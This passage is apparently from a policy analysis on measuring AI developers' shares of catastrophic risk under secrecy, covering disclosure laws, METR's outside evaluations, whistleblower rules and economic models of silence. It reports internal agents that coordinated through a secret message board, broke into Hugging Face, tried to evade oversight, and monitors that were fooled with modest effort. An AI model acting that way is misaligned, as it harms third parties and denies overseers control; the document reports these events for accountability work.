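| Unreleased models | Advance notice of models above 10^25 FLOP that the developer plans to offer in the EU; forecasts of more dangerous models; coverage of purely internal models is in dispute | Nothing that the Act requires before release |
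| Internal use | A description of tasks for models on the EU market, but no amounts unless the AI Office asks | No required details of tasks or amounts |
| Incidents | Reports of serious incidents, with the developer's name and an analysis of the cause | Whatever companies, victims, officials or journalists disclose; no required yearly total |

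## Outside checks and what silence shows

The EU can fine a developer for a misleading answer, but only if someone discovers that it was misleading. The main checks on what developers say are evaluators whom developers let in, employees who speak up, authorities who demand documents, and accountants or auditors who examine records. So far, none of these has produced comparable figures for every developer.

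### Four companies let METR in

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the broadest outside check so far. It examines one danger, a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. It also studied non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public facts it could publish, METR wrote a public report on all four.

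The companies could remove facts from METR's report but could not veto it, so METR could publish conclusions they disliked. The report found that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not ones that would survive a serious effort to shut them down.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some facts matter little to those conclusions but a lot when estimating a company's share of the risk. For example, the number of agents a company runs might not change METR's view that a small rogue deployment was possible, but nobody can compare the company with its rivals without that number. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings.

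The report covers 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) explains that the incidents came from public documents, companies' private reports to METR and METR's own tests. A count by developer would therefore be biased by differences in how much each company disclosed.

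Comparisons of safeguards have the same problem. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Other companies' monitors might have done worse in the same test, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's are weaker than theirs.

METR had inside access to four of the five developers in Epoch AI's compute estimates, so it was probably better placed than any other outsider to compare them. Its decision not to invite comparisons may have kept more information about risk shares from the public than any single redaction did.

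### Six days at OpenAI

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded several other questions:

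- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- how it arose during training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how well OpenAI had investigated the break-in itself

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation.

The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300.

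To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' secret message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a clever way to test a company's records without access to its systems, but both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the test couldn't reveal an event missing from both.

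Members of Congress criticised the terms. Casar (2026), a US representative, objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the logs. The agreed dates also excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and asked whether the company had refused any of the investigators' requests.

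METR, on the other hand, describes OpenAI as very forthcoming with data and answers. Both views can be right, because a company can be generous within a scope it has kept narrow. The narrow scope matters more for estimating risk shares, because the investigators could establish that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, but not how many other incidents had occurred at OpenAI.

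In July, METR had listed the access that a thorough investigation would need. At OpenAI it got only part of this:

| Access METR wants | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype that did most of the work |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
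| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | No; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The first gap is serious. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, estimates in a summary of the report that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the break-in, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either, so the investigators couldn't test whether the prototype would behave the same way again.

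METR also acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its wording and redactions. Any evaluator that depends on invitations has to make the same trade-off between disclosure and access.

### Access like an employee's

In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some could help malicious actors and some, such as compute or training information, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

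METR has shown that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, it found that the company's February report on automated research did not adequately support the report's own conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

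The terms of the November review allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. Readers could see how much they were missing, but they still had to trust METR's judgement. Cotra, who was one of METR's two investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their reasoning and identify evaluators who are too friendly to the companies.

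Publishing evidence would also help outsiders estimate each company's share of the risk, because those estimates depend more on figures than on overall verdicts. If METR rates the risk at two companies as low, one could still carry ten times as much risk as the other.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal information without the company's agreement. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

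The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably leaves out an engineer who runs a data centre, or a researcher who happens to notice strange behaviour in a training run. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

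The protections also don't cover speaking to the press. SB 53 wouldn't have protected the OpenAI employee who told a journalist that related incidents had been happening "for a while", even if that employee worked on safety. Yet the remark gave the public a reason to ask about other incidents, which a confidential report to the attorney general wouldn't have done.

Whistleblowers are most useful for revealing that something exists, such as an unreleased model or a hidden incident. They are much less likely to supply the routine figures needed to estimate a company's share of risk. The number of chips a company uses for research is not dangerous in itself or evidence of a crime, so an employee who leaked it would have little legal protection. One leak would also cover only one company.

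### Subpoenas and letters

Authorities can force companies to hand over documents they would prefer to keep private. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

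A subpoena can cover internal emails and incident logs, which reporting laws usually don't. But it can't produce a count that nobody at the company has made, and the FTC normally keeps what it receives confidential unless it brings a case. The agency's questions also have to serve a consumer protection investigation, which may not require an estimate of how much compute a company uses for research.

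Fifteen state attorneys general used similar powers to order OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face break-in, according to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Such an order doesn't make anything public, but it keeps the company from deleting records that an investigator may need later.

Letters from members of Congress can't compel an answer. Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and received a reply on 31 August that he called insufficient. OpenAI had not said how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet during training or testing. Its reply mentioned earlier activity in May and June but did not describe or count it. Casar and Blumenthal both set new deadlines in September. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports that Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation, which could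 lead to more information if a congressional committee uses its power to issue subpoenas.

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien suggest that Congress ask every company in the industry how many times in the past year an internally deployed model acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company disclosed to the government, an affected third party or the public.

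The two answers together would help correct for disclosure bias. Suppose one company reports that it detected 40 events and disclosed 10, while another reports that it detected 5 and disclosed all of them. Outsiders who knew only about the disclosed events would think the first company had detected twice as many as the second, when it had detected eight times as many. Even with both answers, outsiders wouldn't know how many events each company had missed.

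### Filings, audits and compute checks

Securities law lets investors sue over material misstatements in a share-listing document, so companies have a strong reason to be accurate and these filings are more reliable than most voluntary statements. They have already revealed research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. But companies write them for investors, so they give costs in dollars instead of reporting FLOP or hours of AI work. Accountants usually audit only full-year figures, so a half-year figure like Anthropic's compute bill may not have had a full audit.

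A filing also covers the whole company. The audited accounts of Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are very reliable about total spending but don't show how many chips each company's AI lab uses.

A specialised audit could look for that figure. Several members of Congress want to make some kind of AI audit compulsory. A news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu describes a bipartisan House bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. The US Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors, which would partly answer the complaint about hand-picked investigators. A separate bill from Blumenthal would also require independent audits. But a security audit checks whether someone could steal or misuse a model, so it wouldn't necessarily measure compute or internal use.

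Auditors also need records they can trust, and by Brundage and colleagues' account they can't yet rule out deliberate deception by the company.

Technical checks on chips might eventually help. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part system. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that no company could build up a secret stock.

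A simpler check would compare the chip time a company has with the work it declares. One million H100e provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. If an auditor can account for 90% of that time, 876 million chip-hours remain unexplained. A 10% error in a company's share of compute is small compared with the errors in today's estimates. But at 25% utilisation, the unexplained time is enough for nearly eight training runs at California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The same audit could therefore measure compute well but fail to rule out a hidden frontier model.

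### When silence would give a company away

Outsiders might not need any of these checks if they could treat a company's silence as an admission. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if a seller can prove its product's quality at no cost, buyers should assume the worst when it stays silent.

Suppose five developers contribute 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units of risk. Outsiders know these five amounts, but not which developer has which. Each developer knows its own amount, can prove it for free and wants to look as safe as possible. At first nobody discloses anything, so outsiders assign the average, 30, to everyone. The developers at 10 and 20 look riskier than they are, so they disclose. That raises the average for the others, and the process continues:

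| Amounts still undisclosed | What outsiders assume about each silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | The developers at 10 and 20 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 40 | The developer at 30 |
| 40, 50 | 45 | The developer at 40 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. Only the riskiest developer stays silent, and outsiders can still work out that its share is 50/150, or 33%. If AI developers were in this position, secrecy would hardly matter.

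### Why silence proves much less about AI developers

Disclosure can harm a developer by helping competitors or attracting lawsuits. Suppose this harm is as bad for the developer as looking 12 units riskier. The developer at 10 still discloses, since it would otherwise look 20 units too risky. The average for the others then rises to 35, so the developer at 20 gains 15 units by disclosing. After that, the average is 40, and the developer at 30 would gain only 10 units, less than the 12 it would lose. The last three developers stay silent, and each could have a share anywhere from 20% to 33%.

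Disclosure also hurts some companies more than others, for reasons that may have little to do with safety. Anthropic's main stated reason for redacting METR's evidence was that publishing it could speed up other developers. A company with better research methods has more to lose from disclosing them, even if it is just as careful as its competitors.

Unravelling also requires that outsiders can verify developers' claims. Otherwise, the developer at 50 can claim to be at 10. Sensible outsiders will then ignore all such claims, so safe developers gain nothing from telling the truth. Cotra considers AI companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and about how they manage it, too general and imprecise to verify or disprove.

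Vague claims also let a company seem open while it keeps specific events secret. TNW points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it admitted that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight. At about the same time, it did not disclose that the agents had used a German wiki as a message board, though its officials had known for weeks. Two outside researchers found the activity by searching the web.

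The economist Ronald Dye identified another problem in 1985, and it may be the most important one for AI incidents. Outsiders often don't know whether a company has the information, so a company with bad news can stay silent and look like one that never measured anything.

To see how much this matters, imagine 100 developers, with 20 at each of the five levels of risk. Half of those at each level have measured their risk, and disclosure is free again. The 30 developers that have measured it and found 10, 20 or 30 units disclose. The 20 that found 40 or 50 stay silent, along with the 50 that haven't measured anything. The average risk of a silent developer is

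(50 × 30 + 10 × 40 + 10 × 50) / 70 = 34.3

Outsiders should therefore assume that a silent developer is only slightly riskier than the overall average of 30. The developers at 40 and 50 have no reason to disclose, because silence makes them look safer than they are. Only 20 of the 70 silent developers, or 29%, are hiding anything.

In early July 2026, Anthropic said nothing about its models' break-ins because it hadn't yet looked for them. In late August, OpenAI said nothing about the German wiki although it knew about it. Outsiders could not tell these two kinds of silence apart at the time.

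METR's Frontier Risk Report let companies withdraw without explanation, which created a similar uncertainty. SpaceXAI is the only one of Epoch AI's five developers missing from the report. It may have declined to take part, withdrawn, or never been asked, so its absence is poor evidence that it had something to hide.

One partial remedy is to require companies to say whether they have measured something, even if they keep the result secret. In the example, outsiders would then know which 20 developers were hiding a result and would assume each was at 45. The developers at 40 would gain by disclosing, and unravelling would start again. METR's right to say that Anthropic has redacted something works similarly, because readers at least know the evidence exists.

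Like other reporting duties, such a rule could discourage developers from looking, so regulators would need to require the measurement as well.

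## Which risk-share measures fail under secrecy

Outsiders can infer little from a developer's silence, so they need measures that still work when some facts are missing. Some measures give a wide range with firm limits, while others have no upper limit because a hidden quantity could be any size. A measure can also be biased in one direction, or so easy to manipulate that a company can change its measured share without changing its risk.

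### Compute: wide but bounded

Share of compute is the most reliable measure under secrecy. A company can't use more chips than have been made, so chip makers' sales limit how much compute it can hide. Epoch AI's intervals imply that OpenAI's share of the five developers' compute is between 16% and 42%. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because suppliers report their own sales and large data centres are difficult to conceal.

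If the measure is each developer's largest training run, the public knows much less, but the EU's AI Office can ask developers for the figure. In the earlier three-developer example, the first developer had 60% of the training compute. If the errors are independent and the permitted 30% error is a 90% interval, that share is between roughly 52% and 69%. No other measure lets any observer estimate a share this precisely.

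These limits carry over to risk only if a unit of compute is about equally dangerous at every company.

### The most capable model: one secret can decide the answer

Suppose developer A's best public model has a time horizon of 27 hours, developer B's has one of 20 hours, and models become dangerous only at 50 hours. Based on public facts, neither developer contributes any risk, so there is none to divide.

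Now suppose B also has an unreleased model that is six months ahead of its public one. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, its horizon is

20 × 2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 63 hours

B's share of the risk has gone from none to all, although nothing outsiders can see has changed. Judging by public models, B was the weaker developer.

If A also has a hidden model six months ahead, that model's horizon is about 86 hours. If risk is proportional to the hours above 50, A contributes 36 units and B 13, so B's share is only 27%. Leads long enough to cause this problem are realistic. A's hidden model would pass 50 hours with a lead of 3.2 months, and B's with a lead of 4.8 months. Anthropic's staff used a Mythos-class model up to four months before one was released more widely.

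Measurement error can have the same effect even when no model is hidden. METR uses the times of skilled humans for comparison, and those humans differ in speed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

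That error cancels if risk is proportional to time horizon, but not if there is a danger threshold. If the true horizons were 2.3 times as long as measured, A's public model would have a time horizon of 62 hours and B's would have one of 46, and A would carry all the risk.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons are already well beyond 30 minutes, so this mostly affects comparisons with much weaker developers.

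Hidden models distort a risk-share measure less if it changes smoothly with its inputs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses how much faster Anthropic's models are now improving. A single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Adding recent internal models rules out that explanation, but raises the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That increase would hardly affect a share proportional to the speed-up, though it would matter a great deal if danger began at a speed-up of 1.8.

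If risk is proportional to ability and outsiders can put limits on release delays, they can still calculate bounds on a company's share. But the measure fails if danger begins at a threshold, because outsiders cannot tell how strong a hidden model might be. A company can also easily manipulate the measure by releasing its best model later, which lowers its apparent share.

### Internal deployment: no upper limit on the danger

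Companies publish more about their internal use of AI than they did a year ago. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up covered how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, what that costs compared with their labour, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and that some researchers' use of them cost up to $23,000 a day.

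None of those three figures gives a total. To calculate one from the $23,000 figure, outsiders would need the average bill and the number of researchers.

A company can also choose among figures that give very different impressions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. An extrapolation from benchmarks estimated that the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. Naam's central figure for OpenAI's internal work is about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and the figure for Google is about 9 minutes. OpenAI's "few days" and Naam's 12 minutes can both be right, because a model may manage some long tasks and still fail too many short ones to reach 80%. But the two figures would produce very different risk shares. Naam also complains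 that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for all three companies.

Compute limits how much internal work AI agents can do, because they need chips to run. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each use between 10% and 50% of their research compute (invented percentages) to run models for their own staff. OpenAI has about 900,000 H100 equivalents for research and Anthropic has about 710,000, so OpenAI's share of the two companies' internal work could be anywhere from 20% to 86%.

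There is no similar limit on how dangerous that work is. An hour spent changing the next model's training data could carry more risk than a thousand hours spent answering staff emails, and outsiders rarely know what an agent has permission to change.

An evaluator inside the company can do better, but may still not arrive at a number. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

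### Reach: plenty of figures, but they disagree

The public knows more about users and revenue than about anything that happens inside a company. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the companies' own user counts with estimates from Sensor Tower, a market research firm that measures every app the same way. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) has a more recent count for Gemini.

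| Product | Company's latest count | Sensor Tower, monthly users in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.2 billion weekly, September 2026 | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini (Google) | 1 billion monthly, August 2026 | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | No figure |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None published | 245 million |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 117 million monthly, March 2026 | No figure |

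Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT has 55% of the combined users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But Google announced 900 million Gemini users for the same month, and using that figure lowers ChatGPT's share to 49%. Using Sensor Tower's estimates for all three and adding the latest counts for Meta AI and Grok lowers it to 35%. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had lost its majority, but whether it has one depends on who counts the users and which products they include.

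Companies can also choose a flattering way to count users. A weekly count leaves out people who use a product only once or twice a month. Meta AI and Gemini are built into apps and phones that people already had, so someone may count as a user after very little use.

Revenue gives a different ranking. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at about $10 billion, citing its president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic therefore has 63% of the two companies' combined revenue, but 18% of their combined users by Sensor Tower's estimates. A business that runs thousands of AI agents pays far more than someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes, and may also expose more people to an accident.

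Accounting can change this ranking. Blake reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was revised from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment. Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, so the revision moved OpenAI from level with Anthropic to well behind it. Revenue also depends on prices. Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so its revenue grew more slowly than the use of its models.

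Reach is therefore usable as a range, mainly for harms that grow with the number of people exposed. It will always be too low for a company that keeps its most dangerous work internal, such as B, whose hidden 63-hour model has no users.

### Incidents: biased and easy to manipulate

Disclosure bias makes incident counts misleading, and using them to assign costs would make the bias worse. Suppose developer A has six recorded incidents and B has one, and they split a $10 million bill in proportion to those counts. A pays $8.6 million. If A had looked half as hard for incidents and recorded three, it would pay $7.5 million. If it hadn't looked at all, B would pay the whole bill.

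Companies have some reason to keep quiet even without a bill. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

When one outside body, such as AISI, tests every developer's models, the results largely avoid disclosure bias, but they show only how the models behave in those tests.

### Adjusting for safeguards: a better formula with a worse answer

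Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one has better safeguards. A measure can allow for this by multiplying each developer's capability or compute, x, by the fraction of dangerous attempts that its safeguards fail to stop:

r_i = x_i × (1 − e_i)

Here e is the share of dangerous attempts that the safeguards stop. If e is 99%, 1% get through. If e is 90%, 10% get through, and the risk is ten times as high.

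Multiplying each developer's compute by the fraction of attempts that get past its safeguards is more realistic than using compute alone, but outsiders don't know that fraction precisely enough for the result to be useful. Suppose they know every developer's compute exactly, and OpenAI's share is 28.4%, but they know only that each developer's safeguards stop between 90% and 99% of attempts. OpenAI's share of the risk could then be anywhere from 4% to 80%. If the best safeguards might stop 99.9%, the range widens to between 0.4% and 98%.

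Companies could easily inflate a self-reported score by testing against weak attacks. An outside team could instead attack every company's safeguards in the same way, and this has started on a small scale. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of some safeguards, and the testers found several ways around them. Finding weaknesses helps a company fix them, but it doesn't show what fraction of real attacks would succeed. That fraction may also be different inside the company, where some tests run with safeguards turned off.

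### Marginal measures and the Shapley value: facts nobody has

All the other measures depend only on facts about the world as it is. Marginal measures and the Shapley value also depend on what the risk would be if some developers were absent. Companies can't disclose these hypothetical risks because they don't know them either.

Take A and B again. B has its hidden 63-hour model, A has nothing above 50 hours, and everyone now knows this. How much of the risk comes from each still depends on what would have happened otherwise:

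| What would have happened | Fall in risk without A | Fall in risk without B | Shapley shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B would have built its model without A | 0% | 100% | 0% and 100% |
| B could build its model only by learning from A's published research | 100% | 100% | 50% and 50% |
| Without B, A would have built an equally dangerous model; B didn't need A | 0% | 0% | 50% and 50% |

The two companies and their models are the same in all three rows. An evaluator with every file from both companies might find hints, such as how much of B's code builds on A's methods, but couldn't observe what A would have done without B.

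The Shapley value is much less demanding when the risks are small and independent. Suppose three developers have a 1%, 2% and 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 5.89%

| Developer's own risk | Share of the sum of own risks | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| 2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

The two sets of shares are nearly the same because there is little chance that two developers would both cause a catastrophe, so removing one barely changes how much the others matter. An observer can therefore divide each developer's own risk by the sum, without considering what would happen if developers were removed. But outsiders don't know each developer's own risk. The method also assumes that these risks are independent, which is a strong assumption for companies that copy each other's methods,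 race each other and sometimes use the same faulty tests.

Marginal measures are also easy to abuse. Charnock and colleagues warn of "marginal risk arguments", in which a developer justifies its practices by pointing to competitors with weaker ones. If several companies are near the frontier, each could be right that its own departure would change little, even when the total risk is very high.

### Publishing bounds

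The simplest fix is to publish each developer's full range of possible shares, but ranges alone don't determine how to divide damages. Under the compute bounds, the five developers' lowest possible shares add up to about 55% and their highest to about 167%. If a court charged each developer its minimum, almost half the damages would go unpaid. Secrecy would also reduce what a developer owes, because hiding more facts lowers its minimum.

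A court could deal with this by identifying which companies' missing facts make the range wide. Uncertainty about OpenAI's chips accounts for about 61% of the variance in OpenAI's estimated share of compute. Uncertainty about DeepMind's chips accounts for 22%, Meta's for 10% and Anthropic's for 7%. The court could start from the median estimates and put more of the cost of uncertainty on companies that could remove it. That wouldn't help with the Shapley value or an unknown danger threshold, because no company has the missing facts.

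### Tiers and rankings

Sorting developers into broad tiers requires less precision. Suppose developers with more than 1 million H100e pay three times as much as those with less. By their median estimates, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are above the threshold and SpaceXAI is below it. Meta's median is 996,000, so it is almost equally likely to belong in either tier. It would pay about $0.9 billion of a $10 billion bill in the lower tier and $2.3 billion in the upper tier.

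More tiers with smaller steps would reduce the harm from each such mistake but cause more of them. Tiers therefore suit decisions in which a mistake does little harm, such as which developer to inspect first. An unnecessary inspection of Meta, for example, would take up some of its staff's time.

Inspections could also reduce the problem of hidden models. A ranking by compute can show which companies have enough compute to build a 63-hour model, though not that B has one. An inspector can then ask those companies for the facts required for the other measures. The compute cutoff for inspection should be generously low, because a company with better algorithms could build a dangerous model with less compute.

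### Letting a regulator do the calculation

A regulator could collect confidential data from every developer, calculate each developer's share of the risk and publish only the shares. Developers would keep their trade secrets, and the public would get figures based on actual data.

Publishing exact shares would reveal to every participating developer how much compute each of the others has. Suppose a company knows that it has 900,000 H100e, and the regulator announces that this is 30% of the total. The company can divide 900,000 by 0.3 to learn that the total is 3 million. If the regulator also announces that a rival's share is 20%, the company can work out that the rival has 600,000 H100e.

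Rounding solves most of this problem. If the regulator rounds shares to the nearest ten percentage points, the company can conclude only that its rival has between about 390,000 and 900,000 H100e. That is about as uncertain as Epoch AI's published estimates, so the rival loses little secrecy.

The public would also have to trust a number it can't check. The regulator could publish its method and let an independent evaluator repeat the calculation on the confidential data. This would catch arithmetic mistakes but not false reports from developers.

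No regulator has all the data yet. California doesn't collect compute figures, and the AI Office may not be able to ask about models that never reach the EU market. Governments could combine their data. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows confidential information to be shared with countries outside the EU that have suitable confidentiality agreements. European and American regulators might then be able to calculate a common denominator for developers' shares, though it would still omit developers outside both jurisdictions.

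### A high default for silent developers

A regulator or insurer could also assign a high default contribution to any developer that doesn't provide a figure. Unlike the unravelling argument, this doesn't depend on what outsiders infer from silence, because the default applies whatever the developer's reason for staying silent.

The level of the default affects whether developers have a reason to avoid measuring their risk. Suppose a developer's contribution could be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 units, and it hasn't measured which. If the default is the average, 30, a developer that suspects it is riskier than average has a reason not to measure. If the default is 50, measuring can never increase its charge. The rule must also treat developers that haven't measured properly the same as those that hide a result, or developers would gain by staying ignorant.

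A default of 50 would be unfair to a careful company with legitimate secrets. A company that had found a much better way to train models might reasonably refuse to explain how it uses its compute, and would then pay as if it were the most dangerous company in the industry. The best solution is to let companies avoid the default by giving the figure confidentially to a regulator or approved evaluator. Few trade secrets are so sensitive that no trusted outsider can see the total. This works less well for a foreign developer with good reason not to trust the regulator with its data.

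Assigning a high default to a silent developer would also distort the other developers' shares. If five developers each contribute 30 units of risk, each has a share of 20%. If one stays silent and the regulator assigns it 60 units, its share rises to 33% and the others' fall to 17%, so they gain from its silence. The regulator can avoid this by using its best estimate for the silent developer when calculating the others' shares, and charging the silent developer a separate penalty.

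Defaults work only for facts that a company can reasonably be expected to know, such as how many chips it has or how many hours its agents run. Nobody can reliably measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so a default for that probability would punish developers for not knowing it.

### Verdicts by observer

In the table below, "usable" means precise enough to divide a bill roughly. "Usable as bounds" means the range rules out some answers worth ruling out, and "failed" means almost any answer remains possible or the size of the bias is unknown. The evaluator column assumes access to several developers, like METR's in early 2026. The regulator column is based on the EU's AI Office, which can obtain more of these inputs than any American state agency.

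| Measure | Main way it fails | Public | Admitted evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Wide but bounded | Usable as bounds | Usable as bounds | Usable as bounds |
| Compute of the largest training run | Companies keep the figure secret | Failed | Usable as bounds | Usable |
| Most capable model, if risk is proportional to ability | Easy to manipulate by delaying releases | Usable as bounds | Usable as bounds | Usable as bounds |
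| Most capable model, if danger begins at a threshold | No upper limit | Failed | Usable as bounds | Failed |
| Internal deployment | No upper limit on danger per hour; companies choose the definitions | Failed | Usable as bounds | Failed |
| Reach | Biased in favour of companies that keep dangerous work internal | Usable as bounds | Usable as bounds | Usable as bounds |
| Incidents | Biased against companies that look harder; easy to manipulate | Failed | Usable as bounds, on shared tests | Failed |
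| Safeguard-adjusted risk | Small errors about safeguards change the share enormously | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Marginal measures | Need the risk in a world without the developer | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Shapley value | Needs the risk for every group of developers | Failed | Failed | Failed |
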